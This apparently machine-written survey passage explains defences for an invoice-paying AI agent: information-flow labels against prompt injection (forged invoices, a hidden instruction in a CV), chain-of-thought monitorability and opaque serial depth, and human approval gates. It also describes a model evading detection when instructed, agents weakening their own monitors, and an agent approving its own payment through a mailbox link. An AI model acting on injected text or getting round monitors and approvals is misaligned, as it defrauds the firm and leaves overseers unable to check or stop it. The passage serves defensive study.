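The check stopped every attack even when one model read everything. Hiding text made the checked agent more useful, because a planner that hasn't read untrusted text may still use sensitive tools. But hiding text was not a reliable defence when the planner could choose to read it. Without the check, 21 attacks on FIDES succeeded. Many of the remaining failures on banking tasks were intended, because the policy forbids the agent from reading a file and following its instructions, even if the user asks it to.

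For secrets, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It takes the sequence of tool calls as given and requires that sequence to have the same public effects in any two starting situations with the same public data. It doesn't cover what an observer can learn from the choice of calls. An invoice agent that pays Harrow early only when a rival has raised its prices could satisfy explicit secrecy while revealing the price increase to Harrow. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects after a call that may read secrets.

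Microsoft has since added FIDES to its software for building agents as an experimental feature (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The checks on tool calls work even if the main model reads untrusted text directly. A separate setting, on by default, hides that text from the model. The software also treats data from any tool without a label as trusted and public by default, which is risky for a firm that relies on labels. If an engineer adds a tool for reading text messages and forgets the label, the software treats a forged message as the firm's own data.

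### LLMbda and its machine-checked theorem

Garby and colleagues object that both systems have gaps that are hard to find by reading code. In CaMeL, suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the flag stays "yes" and public, even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

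One criticism of FIDES concerns its deliberate exceptions. FIDES doesn't track what the choice of calls reveals, and it can let short answers through. Each exception is defensible, but an auditor looking at a particular run can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

Their alternative is LLMbda, a very small programming language for writing agents. Besides ordinary computation, a program can send a message to a language model, get its reply, make a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear it. Every value and every conversation has a label, and a model's reply takes the label of the whole conversation that produced it. If the reply is program code, whatever that code computes takes at least the same label. The main theorem is that every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. The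 theorem does not assume that the model is well behaved.

The proof constructs the third list, ω, that compatibility requires:

1. Choose an observer who may see only data up to a certain label.
2. Imagine running the program in a different way, which skips any computation as soon as its label goes beyond what the observer may see and puts a blank in its place.
3. This way of running gives the same list of probabilities for two inputs that differ only in hidden data, because it never uses that data.
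4. Skipping steps can only make a run more likely to finish, so the list is at least as large as either real one. It is the ω we need.

The proof checker Lean has verified the argument, and the theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the model when an agent runs. This avoids a common problem, in which researchers prove something about a design and then run separate software that might differ from it.

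LLMbda still needs exceptions, but each one must appear in the program as an explicit "endorse" command. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't leak secrets, though it can't show that the data deserved trust.

The team's test agent, Randori, first practises its plan on an artificial bank and then runs it on the benchmark's bank. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, about as many as CaMeL without its policies. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. The plan endorsed the file's contents, and the agent paid. This is essentially the forged letter case, and labels cannot distinguish a forged instruction from a genuine one that arrives by the same route. Removing the endorse command blocked the attack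 but also blocked some ordinary work, reducing one model's completed runs from 36 to 30.

Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Planning before reading defeats nearly all such attacks without labels, so a low overall attack success rate can make the labels look more effective than they are.

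### Labels that outlast a task

An agent that keeps records can read a forged invoice one day and act on it the next. In a similar example from *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The account number on the invoice belongs to an attacker.

SPA stores the number with its untrusted label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of the stored item, which is enough to identify the right one, and writes a complete plan without seeing the value. Before any tool runs, a checker follows the labels through the whole plan, including both branches of every condition. The payment would use an untrusted account, so the checker rejects the plan. This is stricter than the list of permitted records that limited the invoice agent's memory, because each record now includes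 its history.

Girrens and Wang split each AgentDojo task into several requests, so that later requests had to use earlier results. When the earlier result existed, the agent retrieved it in 89.9% of cases with label checks on and 95.4% with them off. The checks reduced completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. They also reduced successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2%, and two of the remaining successful attacks occurred in runs where SPA had already rejected the plan. Because so few attacks succeeded even without the checks, the experiment provides little evidence of how much protection the labels add. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack hardly tests delayed injection.

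The tasks are lost because combining labels only makes them stricter. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that once an agent's context is too untrusted or too secret for a call, reading more data cannot make the call acceptable. When a call is blocked, their system searches for a permitted way forward. An authority, which may be a person, can allow that one call without relaxing the label. A registered program can clean the data, for instance by removing secrets, or work out a label for data that arrived without one. If the call failed because an earlier step was missing, the agent can carry out that step.

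The agent can also avoid the problem by reading untrusted text in a child branch, a temporary copy of its conversation. The child inherits the parent's label, reads the text and returns an answer in a format fixed beforehand, such as an order number and either "match" or "query". The software then discards the rest of the child's conversation. A manipulated child can still return "match" when the invoice doesn't match, so the firm has to decide how much such an answer may authorise.

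On 20 simulated office workflows, agents using APPA completed 176, 179 and 180 of 200 runs with three different models, and none of the attacks in those 600 runs succeeded. Much of the completed work depended on the recovery routes. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without child branches and to 35% without suggested remedies, still with no successful attacks. The same team designed APPA and the workflows, so other workplaces may be harder. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out because leading models now resist its attacks without any added defence. An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is therefore weaker evidence for a defence than it was in 2025.

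Kravchenko and colleagues describe their guarantee as authorised and audited release, "not general noninterference for arbitrary agent systems". If a person wrongly approves a payment to the forged account, APPA records the approval and sends the money.

### Where the labels stop

All these systems treat a model call as opaque, so if any of the input is untrusted, all of the output is too. This is cautious but hard to improve on, because a language model computes each new fragment of text from all the text before it. Changing one word of a supplier's greeting may slightly change the probability of every word in the reply. If it does, strict noninterference between that part of the input and the output fails. Software that assumes everything influences everything labels the output correctly but forbids nearly all useful actions. The trained invoice agent is the worst case, because its context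 holds a month of mail.

One response is to find the few messages that a reply seems to depend on and generate the reply again from those alone. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, instead measure how much influence there is. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, starts from the numbers that represent a chosen stretch of the input inside the model. Imagine nudging those numbers at random and watching the next fragment of text. Let U be the nudge, Y the fragment that the model produces and H the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The flow is

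I(U; Y) = H(average of the output distributions) − average of H(each output distribution)

If the output distribution is the same under every nudge, the flow is zero. The more the nudges change it, the larger the flow.

In one example, an agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a high salary. GIF calculates 82 bits of flow from the hidden instruction into the recommendation, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the remaining text. Software could flag the recommendation because untrusted text influenced it more than the criteria did.

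The exact flow is too expensive to compute for a large model, so GIF replaces the model near the given input with a simpler one that has a known formula,

GIF(τ) = ½ log det(I + τM)

Here τ is the size of the nudges (their variance), I is the identity matrix, and the matrix M records how strongly a small nudge in each direction changes the output. Štorek and colleagues prove, again with Lean, that this measure is locally sound:

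I(U; Y) ≤ GIF(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

The term o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The measure therefore underestimates the flow by at most that error, for small enough nudges to one stretch of one particular input. The proof assumes that the model's internal response to a nudge is approximately linear, with an error at most proportional to the square of the nudge's size.

The theorem doesn't cover a change as large as a fraudster replacing an account number, though, or a letter nobody has measured. The formula can also understate a letter's influence when the model is almost certain of its next fragment. Small changes to the letter then hardly change the output, so the measured flow can be close to zero even if the letter is what made the model certain.

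The method looks more promising as an alarm. It found nearly all the violations in tests on three benchmarks, and flows measured on small models were informative about models up to 200 times larger. The firm would still have to decide which flows are acceptable, since a genuine invoice should influence whether the agent pays. If the account number is supposed to come from the register, a large flow to it from the letter would be a good reason to hold the payment.

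### Two versions of the third claim

The firm can restate the designer's claim so that the trained agent satisfies it: "Outside mail affects a payment only by selecting a registered supplier and an open order." The scaffold enforces this by filling in the account and the amount itself. The claim doesn't refer to any module, an auditor can check it by reading the scaffold's code, and enforcing it stops the forged letter. It holds for any model behind the scaffold, just as the label check in Costa and colleagues' experiments stopped attacks on a single model that read everything. It depends on the same conditions as the register claim, and also requires that only clerks can edit the orders. It still doesn't cover payment for goods that never arrived.

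The stronger version is "Outside mail never affects which tools the agent calls." CaMeL is designed for this, and keeps the planner away from untrusted text. The trained agent doesn't satisfy this claim, because it reads a message and then decides what to do. The developer could restore the separation without training a second model by having the same model plan in one conversation and read mail in another. LLMbda lets a programmer write this arrangement, and its theorem holds whatever the model has learned. But the agent was trained with all the mail in view, so it may do its job worse when it can't see the messages. If the developer merges the conversations again to improve the score, the guarantee no longer applies.

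Even when conversations are kept separate, outsiders' text can still influence the planner through training. Costa and colleagues assume that the language model is trusted, and labels on training data do not carry over to the model's weights. If the developer trains next year's agent on this year's mail, outsiders' text in that mail can influence the planner before it reads any new messages.

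## Visible reasoning as a limit on hidden computation

If outsiders' text can still influence an agent through its training, the firm would at least like an accountant to be able to read how the agent interpreted each message. The designer's fourth claim was that this would be possible because modules pass plain English to each other, so whatever the planner learns about an invoice appears in the log. The trained agent has no modules, so no messages pass between them. But it usually writes some text for itself before it acts, which researchers call its chain of thought. After opening the forged letter, it might write that order 2217 matches, that the account differs from last month's, and that the letter explains the change.

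But the agent could also notice the new account, decide it doesn't matter, and write only that the order matches. To replace the designer's claim, the firm needs a limit on how much the system can work out between readable points. Ought proposed a similar limit on each component's unreadable state.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

Most language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates it using the lists for earlier tokens at the same layer. After the last layer, the model produces one new token, which enters the first layer on the next pass.

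Inside the network, information can move to later layers or later tokens, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concluded that any sufficiently long chain of consecutive steps must pass through the chain of thought. If a calculation needs 600 consecutive layers and the model has 60, the model must write at least nine tokens along the way and read them back.

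The externalized reasoning property is the hope that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand it. The first part follows from the network's design, but the second depends on training. A model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words much as people do, though its design would also allow it to use words with private meanings.

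Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy task too, but only from habit, which training can remove. A transformer can compare two account numbers in one pass because the task takes so few steps, so the argument from necessity gives the firm little protection against a careless payment to a fraudster. It would help more against a long scheme, such as planning a month of split payments that each stay below the approval limit. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks involve this kind of planning, but they leave the question open.

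Several kinds of training could make the chain of thought less informative. Rewarding only results does nothing to keep the model's reasoning legible. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may teach the model to write something other than the reasoning it uses. This is a problem for process-based supervision, which judges each step by how good it looks before the result is known. Korbak and colleagues accept that grading the reasoning might still make models safer overall. For the invoice agent, a sensible compromise is to grade the notes it sends to the clerk but not its chain of thought. Grading the notes would still put some pressure on the chain of thought, because the same weights produce both.

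### Depth as the longest path through a circuit

A claim about "long" reasoning is too vague to be proved false. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) replaces "long" with a number called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do between points that people can read.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind count steps in a circuit instead of layers. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that never form a loop. Each gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or transforms a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers don't agree on what a layer is. Some count the rescaling of numbers between two operations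 as a separate layer, and others treat it as part of the next one.

Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step of depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because one can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers has a depth of ⌈log₂ n⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

A small example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

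- In the first hidden layer there is only one input, so each unit needs one multiplication and one replacement step. The depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs side by side, adds the four products in two levels and applies the replacement step. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers and adds the products. The depth is 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. Another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, so the definition takes the best one:

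Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

Here f is the function the network computes, and C can be any circuit that computes f and has size at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without the size limit, C could be a table listing the answer to every possible input, and even very long reasoning would appear shallow.

Because depth is defined as a minimum, it depends on the function and not on how a programmer arranged the calculation. Suppose a program multiplies six numbers by weights, adds the products and then adds a constant. Adding the constant in a separate stage gives a depth of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. But the program can instead include the constant in the sum as a seventh number, and adding seven numbers still takes only three levels, so the function's depth is at most 4.

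For a language model, one draws the circuit for a whole run and cuts it at the readable points, which are usually the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the deepest remaining piece. Nobody can find the best possible circuit for a large network, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound, which is enough to claim that hidden computation never exceeds some depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out such bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the smallest, with 1 billion weights, the bound is

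4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8. For the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, the bounds are 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662.

These bounds hold whatever values the weights take. Another year of rewarding the invoice agent for results would not make its forward passes any deeper. The scaffold's register check also holds regardless of the weights.

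### Designs that allow more hidden computation

Changing the design can greatly increase the depth. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each token's list of numbers, T is the number of tokens, and R is the number of reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | How the opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
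| Recurrent network, which carries an unreadable state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds unreadable states back in place of tokens | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between runs | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In latent reasoning, the model sends its final list of numbers back to the first layer instead of choosing a token. Information can then return to early layers in a form no one can read. The memory in the last row is worse, because a model can load a record that people can't read, work on it further and save the result, run after run. A memory in ordinary text adds no depth, though it can still carry a fraudster's account number, as happened with the invoice agent's notes file.

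Low depth matters because some problems seem to require many steps in sequence. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science holds, low-depth circuits can't solve certain planning problems that an ordinary step-by-step program can. But that result is about problems that grow without limit, so the firm can't use it to determine whether a depth of 5,000 is enough to plan a particular fraud.

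### Redwood's test for a readable point

Everything depends on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave much of that choice to judgement. In September 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a version with more definite criteria. It treats a point in the circuit as readable if:

1. The model learned in pre-training to produce material there that people can understand. This may be text, code or images.
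2. The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few special ones such as a marker for the end of a text.
3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data, for instance as a code for its internal states.

These criteria also rule out backpropagation through a token. Backpropagation works backwards through a network to find how each weight should change. If a developer trains a reader model and a planner model together and runs backpropagation from the planner's error, through the reader's message, into the reader's weights, training could adjust the message in tiny steps towards whatever helps the planner, and its words could lose their ordinary meaning. Reinforcement learning only makes whole tokens more or less probable, so under Redwood's test it leaves messages readable even when it trains the system end to end.

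The criteria for what counts as readable can change the measured depth of hidden computation a thousandfold. In some experimental designs, the model passes a weighted mixture of several possible tokens to the next step instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count these mixtures as readable, since they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood wouldn't, because such mixtures did not appear in pre-training. If a model takes 1,000 reasoning steps this way, its depth under Redwood's criteria is 1,000 times that of one pass.

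For a standard transformer, Redwood gives the approximate formula

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17)

The hidden size is the length of each token's list of numbers, and the sequence length is the number of tokens. The formula assumes that every layer can draw on the whole text, and that certain other widths in the network have typical values. Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and room for 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 = 2¹³ and 131,072 = 2¹⁷,

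60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

A looped transformer runs its layers several times before it produces a token. Running all 60 layers twice doubles the depth to 10,320. If the model instead reasons through 1,000 latent steps, the depth is 5,160,000.

Redwood found no open model with a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that continues, and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will double only every three to four years. Looping a model twice would therefore increase its depth as much as several years of ordinary growth.

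Absolute depth figures can be misleading because people count steps differently. Redwood's bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. Redwood allows a gate to perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, so it can merge several steps into one, and it does more of the work in parallel. Redwood advises companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a known open model's depth, using the same method to calculate both.

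Redwood also defines the system broadly, to include several agents, their memories and the messages between them, but not the people and tools they use. A system of a thousand agents that communicate only in ordinary text has the same depth as one pass of its deepest model.

### Low depth without readable reasoning

A system can satisfy all of this and still leave the accountant with nothing useful to read. Redwood's depth stays the same even if long training on results turns the chain of thought into garbled shorthand. Redwood designed it this way so that a company can work out the depth before it trains a model. A requirement for clean English would also tempt developers to train the text to look clean, which might make it less honest.

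The measure also ignores how much reasoning a model does in each pass. A developer can train a model to do several steps of reasoning in one pass, so that it writes less. The network is no deeper, so the limit on depth still holds, but the model uses that depth more efficiently and the accountant has a shorter log to read.

Readable results may not reveal the reasoning behind them. Text diffusion models write a whole draft at once and revise it repeatedly. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, one draft might give the answer as 8 and the next as 7. Both drafts are legible, but neither shows why the answer changed.

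Messages between agents are a more serious gap in Redwood's measure, which counts a chain of unreadable messages only by the length of the longest path. If a thousand agents that already reason in long unreadable loops start to exchange their unreadable states in parallel, the longest path may hardly grow, even though the agents can now work on one plan together without leaving any text. Redwood therefore suggests also tracking the total arithmetic that a group of models can do while exchanging only unreadable states.

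A limit on loops per token can also fail to limit a looped model's hidden computation, because of the cache. The cache stores the numbers a transformer has calculated for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Suppose a looped model runs its layers up to ten times for each token but has cache space for only five loops per token, so loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Loop 1 for the next token then reads what loop 6 stored for the previous token, which moves information from a late loop to an early one without passing it through a written token. This path can gain about five loops with every token, so after 1,000 tokens it may run through 5,000 loops, although no token received more than ten. The model still has to write tokens, but they could be filler. A correct calculation of depth over the whole run would include this path, which a developer would miss by multiplying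 the depth of one loop by ten.

Depth can also be high for harmless reasons. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers, which by Redwood's count adds 12,200 steps across its 61 layers. These steps involve no learned weights and far too few numbers to hide a plan. Redwood considers the result a flaw in its definition of depth.

### Measuring what a reader can tell

Monitorability is how well someone who reads a system's reasoning and actions can tell what it is doing. Researchers measure it by testing a finished model, whereas they can calculate depth from the design. The firm could run such a test itself by giving the agent 200 genuine invoices, then the same 200 with a new account number, and asking an accountant to tell from the reasoning alone which runs contained the change. If the accountant recognised 180 of the altered cases and 190 of the genuine ones,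 the rates would be 0.90 and 0.95, and the score would be their product, 0.855. An accountant who called every case altered would score zero, because they would recognise none of the genuine ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a score of this kind, with another AI model as the reader, to compare Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reader saw the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or both. Averaged over the tests, Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the reader saw either the chain of thought alone or both. With the chain of thought alone, the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Astra was easier to monitor than Sol only when the reader saw just the actions, and part of that gain came from quirks of particular tests.

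OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of them empty. In a few tests, Astra remained harder to read even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. For instance, changing a question would shift Astra's answers, but the reason in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the change.

In a related test, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how well models solve competition mathematics problems with no chain of thought. It estimated the length of problem, in human working time, that each model solves this way half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When Astra did write out its reasoning, the institute could generally understand it, but found the style more compressed and more phrases unclear.

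Astra can also control the form of its chain of thought much better than Sol can. OpenAI gave the models instructions such as using only lowercase letters while reasoning. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Earlier models did badly on such tests, and OpenAI judged then that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring for the time being. It also warned that nobody knew why the ability was low or whether it would stay low.

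OpenAI also ran tests in which it told Astra to avoid detection, and Astra succeeded more often than Sol. These results show how well Astra can avoid detection when instructed, not how often it would do so without being told to. In other tests, OpenAI found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions.

An OpenAI test supports the argument that long reasoning must be written down. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while doing other work, and chose problems that Astra needs a chain of thought to solve. A reader with access to both its reasoning and its actions noticed every time. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

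Much invoice fraud needs little reasoning. A payment to an unlisted account appears in the bank's log, so the firm can find it without reading the agent's chain of thought. But when the agent mentions a new account only in the last line of its note, the firm can't tell from the note alone whether the agent is burying the warning or just writing badly. The chain of thought might have shown the difference, but the decision to bury a warning is simple enough for a model to make without one.

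### Whether Astra's design explains the decline

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that the model uses looping, also known as recurrent depth. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Tech Brew reported that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said the shift to looping could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

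Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of the company's leading models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes this reply and treats it as fairly reassuring. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers also told critics they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki did expect monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to the architecture. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who was first author of the 2025 argument and had since joined OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to the models' growing intelligence. Pachocki and Greenblatt had also signed that argument, and TNW (2026) noted that it was unusual for its authors to be on both sides of the dispute.

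Redwood Research reads the same statement differently. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI's later models may have been shallower. If GPT-4 had a depth of 5,000 and Astra's predecessor 3,500, Astra could have a depth of 10,000, almost three times its predecessor's, without contradicting Pachocki. Redwood thinks a two- or threefold increase is possible and that greater depth may have contributed significantly to the decline, though it says the cause is unclear. Pachocki also didn't specify whether he meant the depth of one token or of a whole run, which matters if loops can share a cache.

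The system card leaves the question open. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture did not make Astra better at controlling its chain of thought. That ability rose during reinforcement learning, which supports OpenAI's view. But it rose together with the ability to work without a chain of thought, and a deeper network could be one source of that second ability.

The firm may also be wrong to focus on looping itself. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that repeating layers adds unreadable computation before the next token, as any additional layers would, but doesn't suppress visible reasoning. A larger model might also need to write less. If so, the firm should care about total depth and what the model can do with it, whether or not the layers repeat. Looping still deserves attention because developers might be able to add loops much more cheaply than they could train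 a deeper network.

The AI Security Institute's figures show why depth alone isn't enough. The mathematics Astra can do without writing, measured by how long it would take a human, grew almost ninefold, while the model's depth grew perhaps two or three times at most. Depth sets an outer limit on hidden reasoning, but earlier models may have been far from reaching it. A developer can therefore keep its promise about depth while its models do more and more hidden reasoning.

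### What Redwood wants companies to disclose

OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design, so outsiders can only argue about its depth. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report the approximate range of depths across their advanced models and to have a third-party evaluator verify the figures. The evaluator wouldn't need to see the designs. It might be enough to interview employees and give them a way to tell the evaluator if a report is false.

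The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Otherwise a company could invest heavily in an unreadable design before outsiders knew about it. Companies would also say whether their agents share unreadable memories or parts of their caches, since sharing a cache can create a hidden channel while adding little depth.

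Depth doesn't cover everything, so Redwood also asks for evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish what they find. Companies could also compare a model's ability without a chain of thought with its overall ability. Both normally rise together as models improve, so a new method that disproportionately raises ability without a chain of thought would be a warning sign. The comparison can mislead, though, because a model that hasn't practised answering without reasoning may seem less able than it is.

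Finally, each company would publish a policy identifying the designs it considers risky, the tests such a design must pass, and how much monitorability it would give up for better performance. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but hasn't published the limit. When Astra came out, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would need to strengthen its monitoring, for instance by getting models to write more or by examining their internal numbers directly, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

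Redwood admits that its proposal would require companies to reveal some intellectual property. The proposal would allow a customer such as the invoice firm to be given a claim about depth: "Between readable points, this system never computes more than twice as deeply as a named open model." This claim doesn't refer to modules, would be false of a latent reasoner, and still holds after ordinary retraining. But it doesn't rule out the original harm, because an agent can accept a forged letter in a single pass.

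To give the accountant what they wanted from the log, the firm has to add a test result, such as "Readers of the agent's reasoning and actions recognised 90% of altered accounts and cleared 95% of genuine ones." The firm would have to repeat the test after every release, as it would for any test result.

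## Oversight points where a person can check or stop the system

If an accountant finds an altered account in Friday's log, it is too late to stop a payment that went out on Monday. Under the designer's fifth claim, a person approves the plan before the payer runs, so the check comes before the payment. The trained agent has no payer and may not write a plan, but its payments still go out through the scaffold, so the firm can restate the claim as "No payment above $5,000 takes effect before an authorised person approves it."

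This restatement describes an oversight point, a place where an action waits for approval or where a person can stop the system. It doesn't refer to any module, and an auditor can check it by comparing the bank's log with the record of approvals. How much harm the oversight point prevents depends on the person who approves the actions.

### Conditions on the gate

Computer security researchers worked out in the 1970s what such a gate needs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on letting people with different security clearances share one computer, when some of them might write programs to steal secrets. He recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

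1. It is tamper-proof.
2. It runs every time.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time did not meet these requirements. On the Honeywell 635, a hardware check kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with the check suspended, so the check did not always run. GCOS itself would also have failed as the gate, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times.

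For the invoice agent, the check runs every time only if all routes to the firm's money pass through the scaffold. An agent that can open a browser and use a saved company card can bypass it. The agent must also be unable to change the $5,000 limit, the list of authorised people or the record of approvals. This is easy to get wrong. If the scaffold asks for approval by emailing the clerk a link, and the agent can read that mailbox, the agent can approve the payment itself by clicking the link. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, which is a good reason to keep the check outside the agent's control.

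An engineer needs only an afternoon to read the code that compares an amount with $5,000 and looks for a matching approval. Nobody can analyse a language model that completely, so a model trained to ask for permission doesn't meet Anderson's third condition, however reliably it asks.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, adds principles that settle some details. Access should depend on explicit permission, so a payment waits if the clerk never answers. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, so the firm might require two people to approve its largest payments. Designers should distrust the remembered results of earlier checks, so a clerk's approval should name the account, amount and order, and cover only one payment. APPA, the label-based system from Kravchenko and colleagues, similarly ties each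 approval to one exact tool call.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access. The rule is meant to create an opportunity for human judgement, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will use that opportunity.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

A run-time monitor watches a system's steps and halts the system before it breaks a rule. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, the kind that forbid some identifiable bad event. The argument has three parts:

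- The monitor sees a single run, so the rule must judge each run by itself. This excludes secrecy requirements, which compare runs.
- The monitor can't see the future. It can't let a run break the rule now in the hope that later steps will put things right.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up by some definite point.

One of Schneider's enforceable rules is that a program sends no messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks all messages in the second. The approval rule needs a little more memory. The monitor keeps a set of approved payments, initially empty, and adds a payment when an authorised person approves it. When the agent requests a payment above $5,000, the monitor checks whether it is in the set. If it is, the monitor releases the money and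 deletes the entry. Otherwise, it blocks the payment.

Schneider's example of a rule no monitor can enforce is that a customer who pays will get the service. A seller who has taken the money can stop without ever doing anything that rules out delivering later. For the same reason, the firm's gate can't guarantee that every approved invoice eventually gets paid.

The gate can't enforce the version with a thirty-day deadline either, although that is a safety property. Schneider points out that a monitor works by stopping the system's next step, and it can't stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) later refined his setting by distinguishing events a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The firm therefore still needs someone to chase late payments.

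*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends these results to agents that use tools, where many actions are irreversible. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A gate that must decide on each payment immediately can't enforce this rule. If it releases the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops agents that would have sent a confirmation. Software that can hold the payment until the agent produces the confirmation, and then release both, can enforce the rule.

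Ray also shows that a gate can keep a running total for each recipient and day. The firm can use such a total to stop the agent from splitting a large invoice to avoid approval. A better version of the claim is "No payment that brings a supplier's weekly total above $5,000 takes effect before an authorised person approves it."

All this applies to facts that software can look up, such as amounts and dates. Whether an invoice is genuine is a judgement, and Ray treats whoever makes it as fallible, so the gate can guarantee that a clerk approved the invoice but not that the clerk was right. Anyone judging from given information has to trade off blocking good actions against missing bad ones, and only better information can improve the best available trade-off. Ray doesn't prove a separate theorem about passing decisions to a person.

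### How often people approve

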